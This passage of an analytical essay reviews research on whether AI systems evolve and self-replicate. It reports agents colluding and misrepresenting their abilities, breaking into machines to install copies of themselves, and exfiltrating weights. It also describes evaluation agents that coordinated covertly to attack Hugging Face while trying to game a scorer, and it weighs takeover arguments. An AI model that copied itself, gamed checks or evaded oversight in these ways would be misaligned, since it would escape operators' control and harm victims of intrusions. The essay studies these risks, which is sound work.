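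In the other main experiment, eight agents chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents saw what everyone had done and could imitate it, but an agent's success didn't lead to more copies of it.

When collusion needed only four of the eight agents to succeed, 77% of untrained agents colluded in the first round, compared with 36% after one kind of alignment training. If agents choose independently, that training cuts the chance of a successful first round from 98% to about 31%. But one early success can lead the rest to collude. In a run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, five trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, it usually failed at first and then became rarer, often disappearing almost completely. Since the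 training was the same, the outcome depended heavily on how easily the first attempt could succeed.

The effects of training lasted better in a bargaining game, where some agents had to push a number up and others had to push it down. Agents trained for their roles kept to them through six rounds, while the untrained version and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly gave way.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) describes a sharper change in agents that compete for contracts and rewrite their own strategies after each round. Across 50 scenarios and six models, the agents increasingly misrepresented what they could do. Deceptive strategies carried over to new kinds of task, while honest ones often failed outside the setting where they had developed. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, each agent changed its strategy by reflecting on its own results, so the finding is evidence about what language models work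 out for themselves under competition. Selection didn't produce the deceptive strategies, though it could spread them once they existed.

### Competing for an audience

Competition can also act through training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. They instructed it to stay truthful throughout.

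This is selection among pieces of text, followed by one round of learning. It involved no population of models and no second generation. The table shows the percentage of outputs with each problem for the training method that also taught the models to predict readers' comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
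| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest increase, which El and Zou correctly report as 188.6%, was only about three more false posts in every hundred. That would still matter a great deal to a company publishing millions of posts. But the same training made Llama's posts more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood.

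The link between dishonesty and success is also uneven. Qwen's sales pitches beat the untrained model's only half a percentage point more often than chance, but misrepresentation in them rose by 40%. Part of the rise may therefore come from fine-tuning itself and not from what readers liked. Training another copy on versions picked at random would help settle this, as random removal did for Pilgrim and colleagues. At least one gain in persuasiveness was real, since people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's 56% of the time.

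### Whether this is only bad breeding

People chose the selection criterion in almost all of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues picked the benchmarks, Pilgrim and colleagues set the prices, and El and Zou decided to train on what readers preferred. Boudry's objection that the Darwin Gödel Machine is breeding therefore applies to nearly all of them. Borrowing a line from Claude, he likens that system to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria under antibiotic pressure, though Tierra also stayed in a sandbox.

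Boudry extends this to cases where many people select with different aims, as medieval farmers did when their separate choices produced many kinds of crop. In the two markets, the same starting population evolved in opposite directions under different prices. This gives some support to the earlier argument that varied selection pressures are unlikely to all favour selfishness. But having many selectors helps only if their criteria differ. If every customer paid by the token, every population would be under pressure to give short answers.

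The objection is right about the limits of these studies. None of the language-model experiments let capable agents copy themselves without a selection criterion set by humans, and the closest, Hintze's, used tiny models that could only output their own genomes. The remedy was often obvious, too. In the other market, for example, fining wrong answers prevented the collapse in accuracy.

Some of the results don't depend on who set the criterion, though. Tierra's parasites arose without any set criterion. Ofria's organisms got past a human breeder's test, so the danger remains even if the experiment is called breeding. A fall in accuracy from 37% to 10% is the same loss whether it is called evolution or bad measurement. Better tests may not be enough on their own. In Eicher's simulations, the number of deceptive beliefs that became permanent still varied from run to run even when the test's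 correlation with true value was 0.8.

The studies of single agents are harder to classify. Nobody chose a criterion that favoured fewer refusals, but most of the studies didn't select agents for refusing less either. Their relevance to evolution depends on whether adapted agents are then copied. If a company copies its highest-rated service agent along with its memory, every copy inherits the habit of giving refunds, and agents that acquire such habits will leave more copies than those that don't. None of these studies copied an adapted agent and followed its descendants, so we don't know whether the losses would grow, level off or disappear once someone noticed what the refunds cost.

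## Whether AI systems already reproduce outside human control

In the experiments with capable language models, people or their software did the copying. To evolve without that help, AI systems would have to make working copies of themselves, find computers to run them on and keep them running. The copies would also have to inherit differences that affect how many copies each one leaves. By late 2026 researchers had shown that AI agents can copy themselves, and that in artificial settings they can break into other computers to do it. There is much less evidence that the copies could keep running if people tried to stop them, and no capable self-copying system has yet passed on differences that help it spread.

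### Making a working copy

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that lets the model run commands, so a working copy needs both. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told 32 agents to copy themselves but didn't tell them how. Each agent had ten attempts, and an attempt succeeded if a separate copy was running and answering queries at the end. Eleven agents managed this. Larger models generally did better, with success rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

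Pan and colleagues used open-weight models because an agent can't copy a model that it reaches only through a company's servers. If the company switched the model off, every copy of the agent would stop working.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested their own models on separate parts of the task and concluded that the models could do few of them. Most public rankings placed those models well above the ones that succeeded in Pan and colleagues' tests. The results of these tests therefore seem to depend heavily on the chosen tasks and on the software around the model. But Pan and colleagues' agents already had access to the machine they were copying themselves to, a simulated computer on the researchers' own server, so they didn't have to find or pay for one.

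### Obtaining computers and staying on them

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers more of the process. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks of a financial service. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The tasks were simplified, and the institute thought models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

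RepliBench scores each skill separately. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested several in sequence. They told agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of themselves there. The table shows how often the copy worked, first among runs where the agent didn't refuse and then among all runs.

| Model | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
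|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

For the Claude models, breaking into the target was easier than installing a working copy. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Over the next nine months, the models improved mostly by getting better at installing the copy, a step RepliBench had found to be a weak point in 2025.

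The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When Opus 4.6 succeeds, the new agent runs on Qwen and is much worse at the task than Opus 4.6, so the 81% is a poor guide to how fast a lineage could grow.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. New runs began on machines where Qwen3.5-122B had already installed itself. Again excluding refusals, 9% of these runs succeeded in the second round and 6% in the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt until the researchers stopped it after the third copy. The demonstration shows that the process can repeat, but a single chain is not enough to estimate how often it would.

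A population grows only if each copy leaves more than one working copy on average before it stops running. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 16 attempts to produce one working copy on average. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 16 attempts in a row would take 8 to 16 hours if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. This estimate assumes a steady supply of suitable targets. In the tests, the researchers gave the agents the address of a machine with powerful graphics processors, one easy security flaw and no defences. Few servers on the internet have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding ones that an agent can also break into.

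Persistence remains the least tested of the practical steps. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the copy answered queries, and nobody was trying to remove the copy. Pan and colleagues told some agents to avoid being shut down, and at least some of them did, but this was also a laboratory exercise.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". The two studies they had gave conflicting results. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the large improvement between Claude Opus 4 and 4.6. They also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly. For example, the most convincing test of whether an agent could spread across the internet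 would be to release one.

AI companies have made replication less central to their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI now treats it as a research topic, so it no longer delays a release. Outside researchers may therefore have to do more of the testing.

### Whether systems copy themselves unasked

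The evidence on whether agents would copy themselves without instructions is mixed. Müller and colleagues, citing Pan and colleagues, write that AI systems have already replicated "without explicit prompting". They refer to a scenario in which an agent doing an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself so that it could continue. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which Air and colleagues cite, reports that over half of the models tested tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of machines and put under operational pressure.

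Training can also make a model much more likely to copy out its weights. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greenblatt, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence in its own evaluations that models spontaneously try to copy themselves. This is compatible with the other experiments, which put models in situations that gave them a reason to copy themselves. Those experiments show only that models sometimes do so under unusual conditions.

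Müller and colleagues also call Air and colleagues' results "unauthorized self-copying". The word "unauthorized" fits how the agents got into the target machines, but the agents were following the researchers' instructions. Someone who wants to release a self-copying agent just needs one that copies itself when told to, and Qwen3.6-27B refused in only 11 of 59 runs.

### Why copying isn't yet evolution

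If the chain that began in Canada had continued for a year, every copy would have had the same weights and prompt, so the thousandth copy would probably have been no better at spreading than the first.

The copies in Air and colleagues' study differed slightly, because the agents chose different file locations, start-up scripts and settings on each machine. But the researchers didn't test whether later copies inherited these choices or benefited from them. Success fell from one round to the next, but the targets also changed, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were deteriorating. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine they were using. A lineage that reproduced this way would lose any changes its ancestors had made to their weights.

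In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) studied how often a self-copying program can evolve. They generated 3 billion random programs in Avida, the digital world that Ofria also used, and found 170 that copied themselves and whose offspring did too. They then let each one evolve in ten separate populations for 1,000 generations. Most of the programs more than doubled their fitness, but about 3% did not, and LaBar and colleagues called these "evolutionarily sterile". A program can be sterile if almost any change to it stops it from copying itself.

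So replication doesn't guarantee evolution, though it usually led to evolution in Avida. But Avida makes evolution fairly easy in two ways that ordinary software doesn't. Its operators introduce mutations on purpose, in this case in about one offspring in ten, and its programming language tolerates many of them.

LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, found that the self-copying programs that were best at evolving faster replication were worse at evolving new abilities, and vice versa. A self-copying AI agent might likewise become better at spreading without becoming more capable in other ways.

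Ordinary computer viruses also copy themselves, but programmers write most of the new versions. As Boudry points out, some viruses alter their own code to get past antivirus software, but a programmer had to design that ability.

Hintze tried to make very small language models evolve by letting them copy their own weights with random changes. Models reproduced more if their text included good instructions for catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. Over as many as 5,000 generations, their average accuracy rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the code that did the copying. Twelve populations survived because a change had turned the instruction that mutated the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. They then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

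In another of Hintze's experiments, a lineage learned to play the same game perfectly in 107 steps. The difference was that its program mainly varied the playing instructions and left the copying code mostly alone. Similarly, an AI agent can rewrite its notes or add a tool without touching the code that starts new copies, and it can test the change before keeping it. An agent could therefore modify itself the way programmers modify computer viruses.

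Hintze thinks the remaining route for large models is to copy their own weights and then fine-tune each copy on a collection of text that they pass on and change. Researchers have built parts of such a system, but Hintze knows of none that combines them. The changes would resemble Lamarckian inheritance more than random mutation, but selection would still operate if some altered copies spread more than others.

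Prompts may be easier to evolve than weights, because a reworded prompt usually still works. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a prompt that spreads between applications built on language models. *Adaptive agentic worms are here*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes speculation that an agent might care more about spreading a message than about copying its weights, and could then put the message into the prompts of other models, including open-weight ones.

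Müller and colleagues accept that the replication results are "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that the results allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. The results do seem to show that systems can copy themselves and break into machines, as the transition would require. But systems would also have to differ in useful ways and pass those differences on to their copies, which neither experiment tested.

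### Whether many breeders amount to an ecosystem

People could also lose control of selection while still doing all the copying. Müller and colleagues argue, in a passage from their PNAS paper that Boudry quotes, that this may already be happening with open-weight models and agent templates, which are ready-made agents that others copy and adapt. They are easy to copy and modify, and many users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions spread. Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement, and attackers for offensive ability.

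Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was with medieval crops. When someone selects an AI system for engagement or attack, it has traits that person values, so Boudry attributes any harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

AI companions are a good test of both positions. A companion's persona, the character the model plays, is often just a prompt that people can share and edit. In a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so daily. The institute also studied an online community of companion users, who posted at more than 30 times the usual rate during one service outage. Many described anxiety, restlessness or other symptoms of withdrawal.

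Suppose that a typical persona keeps a user for 10 weeks, and that each week one user in ten persuades a friend to copy it. Each user then leads to one new user on average. Now suppose someone writes a persona that says it will be lonely when the user leaves, and its users stay for 12 weeks, so each leads to 1.2 new users. If this persona starts with 10% of all users, it will have about 41% after ten rounds of copying.

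People make every copy in this example, so Boudry is right that the personas haven't gone feral. The personas would stop spreading if everyone lost interest in them, whereas Tierra's parasites didn't depend on anyone's interest. But Müller and colleagues' comparison with ecology better explains which trait spreads. Being hard to leave is a trait that nobody has to want in a companion. The developer may have wanted to help lonely people, and the users may just have wanted someone to talk to. The trait spreads because it keeps users around for longer, even if they later regret it.

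The variety of preferences that Boudry counts on wouldn't prevent this. One user may want a comedian and another a patient listener, but either persona will spread further if its users find it hard to leave.

A company could retrain its model to discourage such behaviour, as Boudry would expect, but users could avoid this by moving the persona's prompt to an open-weight model. The distress during outages suggests that some would try. But the institute's findings show only that people become attached to AI companions. To establish that attachment drives selection, someone would have to measure whether people most often copy the personas they find hardest to leave.

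Calling the personas domesticated wouldn't settle whether humans control their reproduction. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues think control over AI reproduction should be centralised and complete, which is much more control than ordinary breeding provides.

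### Five signs of an evolutionary loop

Rana and Singh suggest judging each deployment by whether it contains a working evolutionary loop. They want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They list five properties to look for.

A company might use AI agents for customer support, with a lead agent that starts helper agents from a template. Each helper can use a web browser and a command line, and it saves notes and small tools that it revises as it works. Every week, the company's software finds the helper that closed the most support requests and adds that helper's notes to the template.

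| Property | In this deployment |
|---|---|
| The system replicates or starts new instances by itself | The lead agent starts helpers, within a budget |
| Changes persist and new instances inherit them | New helpers start with the notes in the template |
| Something produces variation | Helpers rewrite their notes and tools |
| Something exerts selection pressure | The number of closed requests decides whose notes enter the template |
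| The system has access to its environment | Helpers can use websites and run commands |

This system has all five properties, although none of its helpers has escaped or tried to. Suppose one helper in a hundred writes a note saying that it can close requests without checking whether the problem is solved. It closes 22 requests a day while the others close 20. The company copies only the helper that closes the most requests, so the following week every new helper has the note. A variant with a 10% advantage in copying would normally need dozens of rounds to become common.

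The list could also give a false alarm. Suppose the company never changes the template and uses the count of closed requests only in a monthly report. The system would still start new instances, store and revise notes, and measure performance, so an inspector might mark every item as present even though performance has no effect on what new instances inherit. Rana and Singh ask for a "functional" loop, so an inspector should also check that the parts are connected, for example by tracking whether a particular note makes the instances that have it more common.

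A system can have all five properties and still be under human control. The company in the example sets the budget, chooses what to measure and can delete a bad note once someone notices it. The budget matters most because it limits how many instances can run. An agent that could earn money and rent its own computers would no longer face that limit. The UK AI Security Institute examined over 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The company could still stop all its helpers by closing one cloud account. Closing one account wouldn't stop the chain that Air and colleagues set off, because each copy had its own weights and the machines belonged to three different providers.

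## Whether serious harm requires superior intelligence

The model that copied itself from Canada to three other countries has 27 billion parameters and is nowhere near superintelligent. If such systems began to spread and evolve, whether they could be dangerous would depend partly on whether "dangerous" means causing serious harm, loss of control or extinction.

Serious harm means large-scale deaths or losses from which society recovers. It can happen while people remain in control, and people could lose control of systems that still provided for them. Extinction is harder to cause than serious harm or loss of control, because its cause has to reach everyone, including people on remote islands, and keep any survivors from recovering.

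There are four arguments that AI could cause at least one of these outcomes without being more intelligent than people. They rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

### A virus without a mind

According to the argument from biology, simple organisms gained the ability to harm and manipulate much cleverer ones through selection alone. If selection can act on AI systems too, they might become dangerous in the same way. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has five genes and no nervous system. Infected dogs often become aggressive and spread the virus through their saliva when they bite. Almost everyone who develops symptoms dies, and the World Health Organization estimates that rabies kills about 59,000 people a year.

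Rabies shows that an organism doesn't need intelligence to do serious harm, but it has never come close to overrunning humanity. An infected dog usually infects only one or two others, and countries that vaccinate enough dogs get rid of the disease. The example supports the claim about serious harm but provides little evidence about loss of control or extinction.

The best objection to the comparison with viruses is that they have a long evolutionary history. Boudry makes this point about SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, after Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Selection in the wild had shaped that virus's ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, while people have always controlled the reproduction of AI systems. The effects of rabies on the mammalian brain are likewise what remained after countless variants failed, and no AI system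 has undergone comparable selection for exploiting people.

AI systems may not have to discover harmful methods for themselves. Language models learn from text in which people describe how to flatter, cheat and break into computers, so they can start with methods that took people centuries to work out. This weakens Boudry's objection, but it also weakens the comparison with viruses, because a system that manipulates people using what it learned from human writing is relying on a kind of intelligence, even if not a superior one.

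Boudry also points out that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal over time. One reason is that a parasite that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of animals to infect. One exception is a chytrid fungus that has driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, partly because it infects hundreds of species. Some of these survive and carry it to the rest, so the fungus can persist after any one host species dies out.

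An AI lineage that relied on people for chips and electricity would be like an ordinary parasite, in that it would die out if it killed everyone. For the same reason, AI can't drive people to extinction in Lo and Zhao's model unless it can recover from failures without them. The precedent of parasites becomes less reassuring as AI systems depend less on people.

### Many copies at once

Large numbers can make up for a lack of individual ability. *Robot Evolution* compares the uncontrolled multiplication of robots to a plague of locusts, in which each insect is harmless but the swarm can strip a whole region of its crops. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied similar reasoning to software in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). The argument goes roughly as follows:

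1. Developers will build AI that is about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.
2. The computing power that trained it will be enough to run a huge number of copies.
3. The copies might share an aim that conflicts with people's interests, and cooperate on it.
4. A population that large could overpower humanity.

Karnofsky estimated that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The calculation is

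copies = training compute / (compute one copy uses per second × seconds in a year)

Suppose training takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the finished model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a copy writing 50 tokens a second uses 10¹³ operations a second, or about 3.2 × 10²⁰ a year. The training compute would be enough to run about three million copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure is higher mainly because he assumes a far larger training run. But three million is more than twice the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces, and each copy would write as much as a long novel every hour.

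Such copies would start without bodies or territory. Karnofsky suggests they could earn money, recruit human allies and acquire equipment until they had a base that people couldn't easily raid. A human could come up with a plan for each of these steps.

To cause serious harm together, copies of a model would need computers, coordination and time. People own nearly all the computers that could run large models, and the owners can cut the power to most of them. The copies would have to agree on a plan without anyone reading their messages, and keep it up for months, since earning money and building a base both take a while. A conspiracy of three million people would almost certainly leak. Copies of one model might keep secrets better, but they would also share blind spots, so an engineer who found a way to detect one could probably detect the rest.

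The third premise is the weakest, because copies with different instructions and memories might have different goals. Even if it holds, the argument supports loss of control more than extinction, because an AI population that had taken power would still need a reason to kill everyone and a way to keep its machines running afterwards.

### Effects that nobody could stop

Andrew Critch and David Krueger define the danger by an AI system's effects rather than its intelligence. Their paper *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) calls an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if people would be unable to stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try.

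A technology might become prepotent by copying itself faster than people could remove it, or by being far better than people at one important thing, such as winning political support. It could be worse than a child at everything else. Cyanobacteria, which oxygenated the atmosphere, show that transforming a planet doesn't require intelligence.

Critch and Krueger next argue that a prepotent technology would probably kill everyone unless its developers had made a deliberate effort to prevent this. People need breathable air, enough food and a narrow range of temperatures, and most ways of greatly changing the Earth would remove at least one of these. Of the four arguments, this one most directly supports the conclusion that humans would go extinct.

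But defining prepotence doesn't show that anything short of superintelligence could achieve it, and it's hard to meet both conditions at once. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century, but vaccination campaigns eradicated it. Australians released about a hundred cane toads in 1935 and now can't get rid of some 200 million, but the toads haven't transformed the planet. An AI technology would also have to survive its own effects, and it would soon stop working if it made the Earth uninhabitable before machines could run power stations and chip factories without staff.

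### People displaced from institutions

Prepotence is a demanding condition, because even all of humanity acting together would fail to stop a prepotent system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that people could stop if they acted together, but might not.

One argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue. If AI systems did most of people's work better or more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people they no longer needed.

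Changes in one institution could then weaken the others. Companies run mostly by AI might lobby for laws that suit them. A government funded mainly by taxes from those companies could ignore its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do now. Citizens who got their news from AI systems might not object. No system would have to escape or deceive anyone for this to happen, and each decision to replace a person could make sense to whoever made it.

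Competition would push in the same direction, as in Hendrycks's argument. Even people who object to the overall result could be unable to avoid it individually, because an employer who keeps human staff might just go bankrupt sooner.

The main objection is that people don't lose their rights when they stop being useful. Pensioners no longer work, but they own property and vote, and politicians are careful not to upset them. People could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, and a gradual change would give them years to do so. This objection is serious, but the comparison isn't exact, because pensioners live among working people who expect to retire one day and who can strike, refuse to pay taxes or desert from the army. If nobody's work mattered, everyone would depend on rights they had little power to defend.

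The argument also requires AI systems to do most valuable work about as well as people and for less money, though they don't have to be more intelligent than people. An AI system that can't reliably run a small shop won't displace the shop's owner. If systems reach that level, the argument supports loss of control, and perhaps serious harm from poverty. Extinction would require a further step, such as an automated economy using up the land and energy people need to live.

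### Two opposing views

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that weaker systems can do damage, but they think the decisive danger comes from superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people get only one attempt at controlling it, because engineers can study failures and try again only while AI systems are too weak to defeat humanity. Methods that engineers could test only on weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat humanity.

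There is good reason to treat extinction separately, because a disaster caused by a sub-superhuman system would probably leave survivors who could shut down data centres and change the law. This reasoning applies less well to loss of control. A society that had slowly handed its institutions to AI might not get a second chance, even if none of the systems was superintelligent.

The book also suggests that weaker systems can determine the outcome. In its main fictional scenario, an AI escapes before it is superintelligent, spreads a disease, and gains computing power as people come to depend on it. It becomes superintelligent only later, after people have already lost their best chance to stop it.

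Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the danger for almost the opposite reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the danger depends on a system's power, meaning what it can change in the world, and that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. Organisations decide how much access to give a system, and it will have to prove reliable in less important jobs before they let it run anything important. Organisations can also use ordinary safeguards, such as giving each program only the access it needs, keeping logs, and adding automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents and misuse, but consider catastrophe from misaligned AI very speculative.

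This argument describes most commercial uses of AI well, and it is a strong reply to stories in which a system becomes powerful just by being clever. It works less well for systems that obtain access without permission. It also assumes that organisations apply the safeguards properly, which a leading AI company failed to do in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, tens of thousands of agents were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

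Neither model seems to have been superintelligent. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the records, and found its judgement much worse than a human researcher's.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the evaluation, so they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked, not mainly to get answers, and none were after power. OpenAI hadn't set up any check on how answers were found, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

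The incident involved no evolving lineage. OpenAI launched the agents, and the investigation describes no agent copying itself. Information and habits spread between agents through the message board, but no variant became more common by leaving more copies. Selection during training may have made the models prone to such behaviour, since OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose, and Brennan and colleagues, who begin their paper with the incident, note that the observations don't establish this.

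**Restraint.** Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found a few exceptions:

- One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.
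- Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.
- A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. One of them vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to gain access, and the agent dropped the idea.

Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents could still recognise wrongdoing, so the values they had learned from people evidently hadn't disappeared, but those values had little influence once hundreds of other agents were taking part.

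Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. Activity then fell sharply, and on July 13 Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. The agents had obtained private data but still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. Over the following days, agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, but the investigation didn't cover those break-ins.

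This was a serious security breach, but it caused no known deaths and fell far short of the large-scale harm defined above. It was also not a full loss of control, because people could still end the runs and revoke the agents' access, though they did not do so for several days. An attack with a more harmful aim could have done a great deal of damage in that time.

The incident most strongly supports the argument from numbers. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found each other, divided up work and achieved things the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, which is the kind of cooperation Karnofsky's third premise requires. A shared short-term problem was enough for the agents to cooperate, even without a shared long-term goal.

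The attack also shows the limits of using many agents. The agents sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored each other's requests to wait. More importantly, hundreds of copies shared the same false belief about the scorer, and adding more copies didn't correct it. The agents also depended entirely on computers that OpenAI was supplying, and the attack faded when their runs ended.

The other arguments get less support. The agents reasoned their way into the attack, so they were unlike a mindless virus, and people could stop them, so they weren't prepotent. But the investigation was a small example of dependence on AI. The records were so long that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them, but they couldn't have done the work in the time available without it.

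OpenAI had a mixed record on ordinary safeguards. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused several evaluations and erased an earlier message board, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But it restarted the experiments on July 7, and agents were communicating again the next day. Hugging Face had never given the agents any power over its systems, so a rule of granting access only to reliable AI systems couldn't have protected it. It stopped the intrusion by detecting it and cutting off access, but only after the agents had been inside for about two days.

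Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, found the incident far more alarming than its direct damage suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects that by about February 2027, leading models will probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. If the company kept handing its work to AI, the operation might eventually control how the company builds later models.

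This scenario connects the argument from numbers to Yudkowsky and Soares's concern, because sub-superhuman agents would help determine what a superintelligence was like. But it requires several things that were missing in July. The agents rarely tried to hide from people, and their aim lasted only as long as their task. Readers of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection. One suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task. That may well be right about the motive, but the motive matters little to the victim of a break-in.

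Other companies have had smaller incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during evaluations. In each case, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. Such events therefore seem to be rare, though a search like this can miss incidents it isn't designed to detect.

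### Limited ability as a safeguard

METR's work on Anthropic suggests why nothing worse has happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The first claim in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without anyone noticing.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed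 the review, but made no redactions.

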